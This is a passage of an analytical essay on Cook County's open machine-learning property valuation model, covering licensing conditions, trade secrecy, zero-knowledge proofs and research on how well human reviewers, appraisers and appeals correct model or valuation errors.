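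Konrad and colleagues would instead license each use separately, because a system can do well at one task and badly at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Similarly, a model in Cook County could be reliable for suburban bungalows but not for run-down mansions.

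Their proposal has six conditions. The right-hand column of the table applies them to Cook County.

| Condition | Cook County's residential model |
| --- | --- |
| A defined area of use | Homes other than condominiums, which have a separate model |
| Independent checks | Outsiders can rerun the model and conduct ratio studies |
| Monitoring after release | The office tests each new model on recent sales, and later sales allow further tests |
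| A named party who is responsible | The elected assessor |
| A way to contest the result | Owners can appeal |
| Set triggers for withdrawal | The model's documentation gives none |

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if it is not, and the lowest score decides whether the model can be used. Cook County would score 1 on five conditions and 0 on the sixth, so it could not use its model until it set a trigger for falling back on another one. That seems harsh for an office that has to value every home, but the missing condition is sensible and the county could meet it easily. It already trains a simple linear model each year for comparison, so it could decide in advance which test results would make it switch to that model.

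The scoring is crude, since an appeal system that takes three years could get the same score of 1 as a system that takes three weeks. Konrad and colleagues do ask for response times and outcomes to be documented, and they don't present the score as a validated measure. They also cite a review which found that only 9 percent of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US regulator contained a plan to study the device's performance after release.

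Defenders of openness can accept most of this. Independent checking is one of the six conditions, and for a valuation model, open code and data are probably the cheapest way to provide it. A licensed auditor needs the office's permission and usually its money, but a hostile journalist can download the files without either. Rob Ross, the office's former data chief, said at the 2019 launch that he expected outsiders to improve the model as well as check it.

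This reply is strongest for public bodies. Kroll and colleagues are right that code alone proves little, but that is mainly a reason to publish the data, run identifiers and later changes with it, not to withhold it. Without public files, the six conditions would leave owners dependent on auditors they did not choose.

### Trade secrets and gaming

A company that sells valuations has a better reason for secrecy than a tax office does. Its model may be its main asset, and a competitor who obtained the code and data could copy it. Even without them, a competitor with unlimited queries could value thousands of homes and train an imitation on the results.

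Some people could also exploit a model they can inspect. The risk is small for property tax, because owners can't change how far a house is from the lake, and those who hide an extension to save tax don't need the code to know that floor area raises the value. The risk is greater for a lender. If its model's forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, about 230 of every 10,000 homes would sell for at least 20 percent less than their estimates. Someone who knew the local market and could query the model freely might find some of these homes and borrow against only those, which would make the model's average error a poor guide to the lender's losses.

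The EU Court of Justice ruled on trade secrecy in automated credit assessments on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the rating, it invoked trade secrecy. EU data protection law gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

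The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

For a house, the equivalent would be a statement such as "with one bathroom instead of two, the estimate would be $9,000 lower". Publishing the trees would instead help a researcher check whether the model treats a whole neighborhood badly, which no explanation of a single case can reveal. The ruling concerns what one person can demand about one decision, so it doesn't make open code redundant.

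The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

### Checking a secret model

In a confidential audit, an outside expert examines the code, data and logs under a promise of secrecy and publishes only the conclusions. Such an audit is useful even where the code is public, because the expert can see things that an office should never put online, such as photos of people's bedrooms or the notes on an owner's appeal.

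An auditor can draw firm conclusions from a modest sample. Suppose they pick 400 final values at random, trace each one through the logs and find no unexplained change. If a share *p* of all final values had unexplained changes, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.75 percent, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true share is no higher than that. Among 1.1 million homes, a share of 0.75 percent would still mean more than 8,000 homes with unexplained changes.

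The public has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the vendor for future work. The vendor could also show the auditor one model and use another. Cryptography can remove the second problem:

1. Before it values any homes, the vendor publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the model from it, and the vendor can't later find a different model that fits.
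2. For each home, the vendor's software produces an estimate and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a file showing that the committed model gives this estimate for this input record, without revealing anything else about the model.
3. The lender or owner runs a small program that checks the proof against the commitment, the record and the estimate.

The auditor can then examine the committed model once, and everyone else can verify that the vendor used it for their home. The proof would still be valid if the model were bad or the home's record listed a garage that doesn't exist.

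Such proofs are feasible for decision trees. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020), Zhang, Fang and colleagues proved the accuracy of a tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 cases in 250 seconds, or 0.05 seconds per case. If the time grew in proportion to the number of trees, a boosted model with 1,000 such trees would take about 50 seconds per home. Covering 1.1 million homes would then take around 640 days on one computer, or about a week on 100. Better methods or smaller trees could reduce this considerably. Large neural networks are harder, but Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove an output of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

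In 2026, computing time should not prevent a valuation vendor from offering proofs, at least for individual loans. The greater obstacle is probably that someone has to convert the whole calculation, including rounding and any special rules, into a form the proof system can handle, and few lenders have staff who could check that work. Cook County has no secret model to protect, so it could use the much simpler method of publishing the commitment and the random number, which would let anyone with the files confirm that they match the commitment.

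### Cook County after the 2026 election

The county's openness depends heavily on who runs the assessor's office. Patrick Hynes left the office in 2020, frustrated with Kaegi's leadership, and defeated Kaegi in the March 2026 Democratic primary, according to *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows ‘stability,’ detente with appeals board* (Quig, 2026). Hynes then won the general election on November 3 against the Libertarian Nico Tsatsoulis.

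It is unclear whether the new assessor, Pat Hynes, will keep publishing the code and data. Asked about greater transparency in a post-election interview, WTTW News' *Pat Hynes on Winning Cook County Assessor Race, Easing Tax Burdens* (2026), he said he wants well-trained employees who can resolve a taxpayer's problem the first time. The Civic Federation's *The Future of Property Tax Assessments*, a summary of the two Democrats' views, lists better data collection and modeling among his themes. Neither source includes a promise to publish the model or a plan to stop.

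The 2019 announcement doesn't suggest that the law required the release, so a successor may be free to end it. The code already published would be hard to withdraw, because its license allows anyone to keep, change and share it, and the Cook County Assessor's Office's GitHub page shows 20 public copies of the residential model. But old copies are little help in checking new values. Residents could go back to freedom of information requests, which are slower and would probably produce less usable files.

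The next reassessment covers the city of Chicago, which Hynes calls the largest of the three areas the office values in turn. If the office publishes the input files for 2027, as it did for the six previous years, outsiders can rerun the model for Chicago homes too.

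## How often do human reviewers catch wrong outputs?

Outsiders who rerun a model usually find its errors after the values have taken effect. A reviewer can catch them earlier, and many laws and office procedures rely on this. Most of the evidence on how well review works comes from fields other than valuation. In experiments on data entry and medicine, people caught from about a fifth to more than four fifths of wrong outputs, depending on the kind of error and who was checking.

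### Professionals choosing between applicants

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether people who hire or lend for a living would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). To create a pool of applicants, the researchers had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes, then play a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and decided how much to pay back. Their results on the addition task represented job performance, and the amount they repaid represented reliability as a borrower.

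The researchers trained models to predict these results from personal details. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, while the "fair" models could use neither. The generic models strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more. About a third worked alone, a third saw a fair AI's recommendations and a third saw a generic AI's. The researchers warned those who saw the generic AI's recommendations that relying on them might lead to discrimination.

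The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but they followed both only weakly. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

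The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals working alone favored women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Even a small bias adds up when it always favors the same group. If advice raises a man's chance of being chosen over an equally good woman from 50 to 55 percent, 1,000 such choices will result in about 550 men and 450 women being selected, and nobody could detect the bias by looking at a single pair.

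The experiment was a hard test of the professionals' fairness because most of them would have earned more by following either AI than they did from their own choices, although they had been warned about the generic one. They also saw each applicant only as a list of facts and could not interview anyone. In follow-up sessions with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

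### Typing errors and errors of meaning

A reviewer should be more likely to catch errors that are visible in a single case. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and one figure from the AI, which the worker had to accept or reject. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves so they could plant errors of known types.

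| Planted error | Share caught |
| --- | --- |
| A typing error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions printed on the screen | 31% |

Participants were right about two thirds of the time. That is not much better than the 57 percent they would have scored by rejecting every figure, since four of the seven scored tables contained an error. They also rejected correct figures. One looked wrong to anyone who did not know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 percent accepted it.

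A tax office should expect a similar gap. A reviewer with the building plans will often notice two swapped digits in a floor area, but may well accept a sale between parent and child as evidence of the market price because the figure looks plausible. An office that judged its reviewers by the typing errors they corrected would overestimate how well they catch other errors.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was about the same as that of the others (68 percent against 66 percent). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three answers were all right or all wrong.

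People with a favorable view of AI missed more errors than skeptics. Fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the skeptics may explain their better results.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Unlike the online workers, who were new to emissions tables, doctors have years of training in diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

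*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with the planted errors 73.3 percent. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average score on those cases was about 62 percent. Scores were lower even though consulting ChatGPT was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of the participants did so. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

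*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides data on how often doctors catch wrong outputs in dermatology. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a language model that searches textbooks and guidelines and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts let us separate the cases where CORA was right from those where it was wrong.

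| | CORA was right (644 decisions) | CORA was wrong (92 decisions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right before seeing CORA | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Doctor right after seeing CORA | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

When CORA was wrong, the doctors did worse than they had done alone, giving up 17 right answers. They gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. A passage about the right disease can look like proof without establishing the diagnosis. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations, so harder questions may have produced both the convincing passages and the changes of mind.

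Experienced reviewers catch more wrong outputs, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

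Doctors' results also depend on what they see beside the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors, in which scores were 7.6 points higher when the screen showed how reliable each AI answer was likely to be.

### When a person and a model beat the better of the two

The dermatologists were more accurate with CORA than without it, but less accurate than CORA alone. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5 percent), while the dermatologists using it were right in 82.6 percent.

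In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as a standardized difference, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74 percent of people without it if scores follow a bell curve. But the combinations scored 0.23 lower than whichever partner was better alone.

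The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI beat people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One set of experiments with the same design shows both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
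| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has no basis for rejecting the AI's answer.

The results varied widely between experiments. The comparison is strict because the better partner is chosen after the results are known, so that partner gets the benefit of any luck. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, also notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to experiments from 2022 and 2023.

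In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

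People working with AI do sometimes outperform the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), the language model GPT-4o answered 71 percent of questions correctly by itself, and people working with it did better. *AI Consilium* (2026) lists a randomized trial from the same year in which working with AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

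Some arithmetic shows why a reviewer can make a good model worse. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

CORA's error rate, *e*, was 12.5 percent. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 34 percent of the cases CORA got wrong, and with a wrong answer in 10 percent of the cases it got right. This added 4.2 percentage points of accuracy and removed 9.1, so accuracy fell from 87.5 to 82.6 percent. The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. If a model is wrong only 2 percent of the time, a reviewer who corrects 80 percent of its errors still lowers accuracy if they also change more than about 1.6 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

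### The child-welfare screeners

The best evidence in favor of reviewers comes from real work. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. It predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. For a time, a fault caused errors in some of the inputs, including those on a family's history with child welfare, so staff saw wrong scores.

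In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this accident to study what the staff did, and found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarizes the study, attributes this to the workers' freedom to look up the correct information in the county's data systems and take it into account.

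This evidence is stronger than the experiments in that nobody planted the errors, the screeners did not know that anyone would test them on these cases, and the decisions affected real families. However, a score counts as "wrong" here if it differed from what the tool would have calculated without the fault, not if it differed from the family's true risk. The finding also shows only that screeners overrode faulty scores more often than sound ones, not that they caught most of the faulty ones.

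The screeners' main advantage was probably that they could see the family's history themselves. A property reviewer can likewise look up a floor area, but no document shows whether the model misjudged the neighborhood.

Other research also suggests that laboratory studies make reviewers look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Of the nine that found bias, five used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. The survey's explanation is that people without a stake do the minimum.

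That can't be the whole explanation, since the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced misrated most of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. But rating a mammogram takes judgment, which the AI's opinion can sway, whereas anyone with access to a family's records can look up its history.

### Police officers and judges

Outside the laboratory, reviewers have erred in opposite directions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where software compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people and officers decide whether each match is credible. The officers judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. At least two thirds of the matches they accepted were therefore false, even if they accepted every true one.

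American judges, by contrast, often override tools that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. According to the studies Green cites, they frequently reject recommendations to release, which has raised detention rates, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A high override rate therefore shows that reviewers are willing to disagree with the model, but not that they disagree in the right cases.

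### Why reviewers miss errors

**Rare errors** give reviewers little reason to stay alert. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, someone who approves everything without looking is right 98 percent of the time and may never learn of the errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. The experiments can't show how much rarity affects reviewers, because their errors were common. CORA was wrong in one in eight decisions, the mammogram suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, and the emissions figures in four of seven. Reviewers of a more reliable system might catch a smaller share of its errors.

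**Time pressure** can make a real check impossible. ProPublica, a US news organization, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, after software had flagged them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to open a patient's file. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Mass appraisal could create similar pressure. An analyst who has a 40-hour week to review 5,000 homes can spend about 29 seconds on each.

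Accepting an output usually takes one click, while rejecting it may require a correction, a written reason and a supervisor's approval. In the emissions experiment, having to type in a correct figure was alone enough to make people reject fewer wrong ones.

**Lack of authority** can stop reviewers from acting on errors they notice. NaviHealth, owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days patients would need in a nursing home after leaving the hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had given staff a target of keeping stays within 3 percent of the prediction, and later within 1 percent. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. If the target applied to the average across an employee's patients, an extra week for one patient had to be offset by shorter stays for others. UnitedHealth has said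 that the tool serves as a guide and does not decide coverage. But staff who saw that a patient could not yet walk would have known that extending the stay beyond the prediction counted against their target.

Green describes a further problem that more time or authority would not solve. Offices usually adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making them. Reviewers can avoid this problem when they have information the model lacks, because they then don't need to be better at predicting than the model. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, as the doctors in Pakistan showed.

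### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. They fall into three groups.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No decision "solely" by computer | 20 | An office can comply by having someone approve everything |
| A person keeps discretion | 14 | People tend to override the wrong outputs |
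| "Meaningful" human review | 7 | No policy defines it, and the usual ingredients rarely work |

The usual requirements for meaningful review are that people can override the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. Judges can already override algorithms. Green cites the apartment-price experiments, among others, to show that seeing how a model works can make people worse at spotting its mistakes. People also find it hard to weigh all the information independently, because an algorithm draws their attention to the factors it measures.

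Green's larger complaint is that requiring a reviewer makes bad tools acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, but allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they must not do that.

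Requiring human review also shifts blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had given them such an unreliable system.

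Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist whose work Green cites, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organization that chose it. By signing off, the analyst with 29 seconds per home would accept responsibility for errors that nobody could have found in that time.

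### Institutional oversight, and some replies

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, under which an agency must show that using an algorithm in an important decision is justified before it may do so. He does not want algorithms to decide alone.

Under Green's proposal, the agency would first have to show that its use of an algorithm is appropriate. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, how much people are involved should depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in open, rigorous tests. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is reliable, the agency can leave it mostly to the algorithm, and too much human involvement could do harm. In mixed cases, people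 should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

By this standard, an office could rely largely on a well-tested model to value an ordinary suburban house, but if the house has earthquake damage, a person needs to judge what is missing from the record.

If the agency wants a reviewer, it must also produce evidence that the review works. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, then running experiments with the staff who will do the job, and monitoring overrides once the system is in use. None of the policies he examined requires such a test in advance. Finally, the agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city council approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting.

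The evidence since 2022 supports much of this, but Green's claim that discretion does not improve outcomes is too sweeping. His article covers the Allegheny screeners in half a sentence, although they are among the few reviewers anyone has studied during a real fault. Where the law or the public will not accept a decision by computer alone, the right comparison is between people with the model and people without it. In both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, people decided better with the model on average.

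Reviewers may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. An owner can show a person photographs of dry rot and get an answer, and many people would want that even if it rarely changed the valuation. Green accepts that some decisions call for human judgment. He objects to presenting the reviewer as protection against the model's errors without evidence that reviewers catch them, and the other benefits of having a reviewer don't answer that objection.

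Green's own proposal needs evidence too. He calls robust public participation in such decisions an open challenge, and a council may understand a valuation model no better than the analyst does. If the council approved a bad model after a poorly attended meeting, the model would gain the same undeserved legitimacy that Green fears from a reviewer who approves everything.

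## Do people's changes make valuations better?

Analysts, appraisers and appeal boards can change a home's estimated value before it reaches a tax bill or loan file. Later sales sometimes show whether the changes made the estimate more accurate. The results are mixed, partly because people who value property often already know someone else's estimate.

### Agents and the listing price

In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students in Tucson, Arizona, tour a house and estimate its value. Everyone received a packet of the usual material, including recent sales nearby, but the researchers varied the listing price. In the first experiment, agents who saw a listing price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and agents who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. This tendency for estimates to shift toward a number someone has already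 seen is called anchoring.

The anchoring index measures the strength of the anchoring effect by dividing the gap between the two average estimates by the gap between the two anchors. It was 41 percent for the agents ($7,379 divided by $18,000) and 48 percent for the students, so experience helped only a little. Few of the agents named the listing price among their main considerations. Only 21 agents took part in that experiment, but a second one, with 47 agents and a more expensive house, also found an effect. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later field experiment, reports an index of 67 percent for agents.

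It can be reasonable to let a listing price influence a valuation, because sellers know their own homes. Models use listing prices too. In 2021 the property website Zillow reported a median error of about 2 percent for homes on the market and about 7 percent for other homes. The agents in Tucson went wrong because the researchers had made up the listing prices, and the agents had no way of knowing that.

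A reviewer who starts from a model's estimate is in a similar position. The estimate is usually informative, but it can be badly wrong for a particular house. If it is $40,000 too high because the house has dry rot, and the reviewer is anchored as strongly as the Tucson agents, the reviewer's figure will be about $16,000 too high.

### Appraisals that match the contract

US mortgage appraisers usually know the contract price when they value a home for a purchase. If they made independent estimates, and buyers on average paid the market value, about half of the appraisals would be below the contract price. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura, 2017) found that fewer than 10 percent were, and that about 30 percent matched the price exactly. Exact matches were more common where a slightly lower value would have pushed the borrower into a more expensive band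 of mortgage insurance.

Appraisers have an understandable reason to avoid valuing a home below its contract price, since a low value can stop the sale and annoy everyone involved, while a value above the price changes nothing. The contract price is also good evidence of value, so some agreement is reasonable. To separate these two explanations, *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of appraisals of the same homes, in which only one appraiser knew the contract price. The appraisers who knew it tended to give higher values, and selected and adjusted their comparable sales differently.

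It is hard to say whether appraisers or models are more accurate, because an appraiser who copies the contract price has an error of zero when a researcher compares the appraisal with the sale price. A model that wasn't given the contract price will look worse. A fair comparison would use appraisers who don't know the price either, but there is much less data on them.

Errors also differ by the racial and ethnic makeup of the neighborhood. *Racial and Ethnic Valuation Gaps in Home Purchase Appraisals* (Freddie Mac, 2021) examined more than 12 million appraisals from 2015 to 2020. The appraisal was below the contract price for 12.5 percent of homes in majority-Black areas and 15.4 percent in majority-Latino areas, compared with 7.4 percent in white areas. A buyer whose appraisal is low may have to find more cash or lose the house.

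Refinancing has no contract price for an appraiser to copy. *Appraising the Appraisal* (Williamson and Palim, 2022), a study by two Fannie Mae researchers, compared refinancing appraisals with automated estimates of the same homes. Relative to those estimates, Black owners received slightly lower appraisals than white owners. A clearer pattern was that appraisers overvalued white owners' homes more often, especially in majority-Black neighborhoods. But the automated estimates also came from a model, and Zhu, Neal and Young's work shows that models have their own problems in majority-Black neighborhoods, so a gap between an appraisal and a model's estimate can't by itself show which is wrong.

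### Cook County before 2018

Cook County's old system relied heavily on manual changes. In 2017 the county asked for an outside study of its residential values for 2014 to 2016. Civic Consulting Alliance's *Residential Property Assessment in Cook County* (2018) measured those values after each step, using the coefficient of dispersion (COD), the price-related differential (PRD) and the price-related bias (PRB). The PRB is the proportional change in the assessment ratio when a home's value doubles, so a PRB of −0.13 means a home worth twice as much has a ratio 13 percent lower.

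| Step | COD (target 5 to 15) | PRD (target 0.98 to 1.03) | PRB (target −0.05 to 0.05) | Homes whose value changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 25 | 1.14 | −0.18 | |
| After hand review | 15.1 | 1.06 | −0.11 | 92% |
| After appeals to the assessor | 14.6 | 1.07 | −0.12 | 14% |
| After appeals to the Board of Review | 15.4 | 1.09 | −0.13 | 15% |

On these figures, hand review looks like a great success. Staff changed nearly every value, almost half of them by at least 10 percent, and both accuracy and fairness improved. (The study's text says that regressivity got worse at each step, but its own figures show an improvement at hand review and a decline after appeals.)

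The staff seem to have treated sold and unsold homes differently, raising the values of 52 percent of sold homes but only 30 percent of unsold ones. This suggests sales chasing, where an office moves a home's value toward its known sale price. Suppose the model values two identical houses at $200,000 and one of them sells for $250,000. If an analyst raises only that one to $250,000, it will look perfectly valued in a ratio study, but the owner of the unsold house will pay 20 percent less tax than the owner of the sold one.

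Some of the improvement was probably real. Civic Consulting Alliance found that the COD fell 71 percent more in townships where it suspected this practice than in the others, so it fell in the others too. The study doesn't show how much valuations improved for homes that had not sold. The assessor's legal counsel denied the charge, telling reporters that the office "does not sales-chase", according to ProPublica.

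The effect of appeals is clearer. Owners of expensive homes appealed much more often, and their appeals were about as likely to succeed as anyone else's. At the assessor's office, 34 percent of homes worth more than $500,000 received a reduction, compared with 6 percent of those worth less than $200,000. The legal assessment level was 10 percent of value, but by the end of the process the median was 12.2 percent for the cheapest tenth of homes and 9.6 percent for the most expensive tenth.

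The Chicago Tribune and the University of Chicago had already reported in 2017 that measures of fairness got worse after appeals in every year from 2009 to 2015. In a reply printed by Capitol Fax, Joseph Berrios, then the assessor, said that most people appealed without a lawyer and that half of the appeals to his office succeeded. He also objected that the Tribune had included estate sales and other transactions that were not at market price. This technical objection is fair, but the study the county itself commissioned reached the same conclusion about appeals.

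### The new model and Berry's evaluation

The values began to improve before Berrios left office. According to a report published by the Cook County Assessor's Office, the model for the 2018 reassessment of Chicago was better than the one for 2015, and hand review changed relatively few values. But appeals to the assessor changed considerably more values than in 2015, and by larger amounts.

Fritz Kaegi became Cook County Assessor in December 2018 and introduced the machine-learning model that the county now publishes. His office's *New Study Shows 2019 Cook County Property Tax Assessments Met Standards* (2021) reports that the assessors' professional body studied the northern suburbs and found that the initial values for 2019 met the standards for accuracy, uniformity and fairness.

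*U. of C. study finds Kaegi made property assessments fairer* (Sawyer, 2025) describes a September 2025 report by Christopher Berry, a professor at the University of Chicago, who evaluated the years from 2019 to 2024 by comparing assessments with sale prices in different price bands. In Berrios's last years, the cheapest 5 percent of homes other than condominiums were assessed at the equivalent of 125 percent of their sale prices, and the most expensive 5 percent at 82 percent. Owners of the cheapest homes therefore paid about 52 percent more tax per dollar of value than owners of the most expensive. Berry found that under Kaegi every price band was within 10 percent of its correct share of the tax, and the most expensive homes were, if anything, slightly overtaxed.

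According to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025), Berry estimated that owners of the cheapest 70 percent of homes paid $1.9 billion less under Kaegi than they would have paid under the old system. The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* instead describes the $1.9 billion as tax that had shifted between owners from 2010 to 2018. The assessor's version fits the other accounts better. If it is right, the estimate depends on the assumption that the old pattern of errors would have continued, which nobody can check.

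Berry also had criticisms. Cook County is supposed to assess homes at 10 percent of market value, but the median fell from 8.8 percent under Berrios to 8.6 percent in Kaegi's first term and 8.2 percent in the second. Berry suggests that one cause was the pandemic, when the office cut values because it expected prices to fall more than they did.

Undervaluing every home by the same percentage doesn't change how homeowners split the tax among themselves. A $200,000 home and a $400,000 home pay one third and two thirds of their joint bill whether the office assesses both at 10 percent or both at 8.2 percent. But businesses pay a larger share of the tax when homes are undervalued.

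The $1.9 billion figure came from data that anyone can download, and the assessor's office did not fund the work. But Berry was already involved in the dispute. He had criticized Berrios's system in the Tribune and helped build an earlier model that the office never used, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Value judgment*. The evaluation also compares two administrations, and Kaegi changed the data, the staff, the software and the rules for excluding bad sales. The evaluation therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from any one of these changes.

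### Can anyone measure the hand review?

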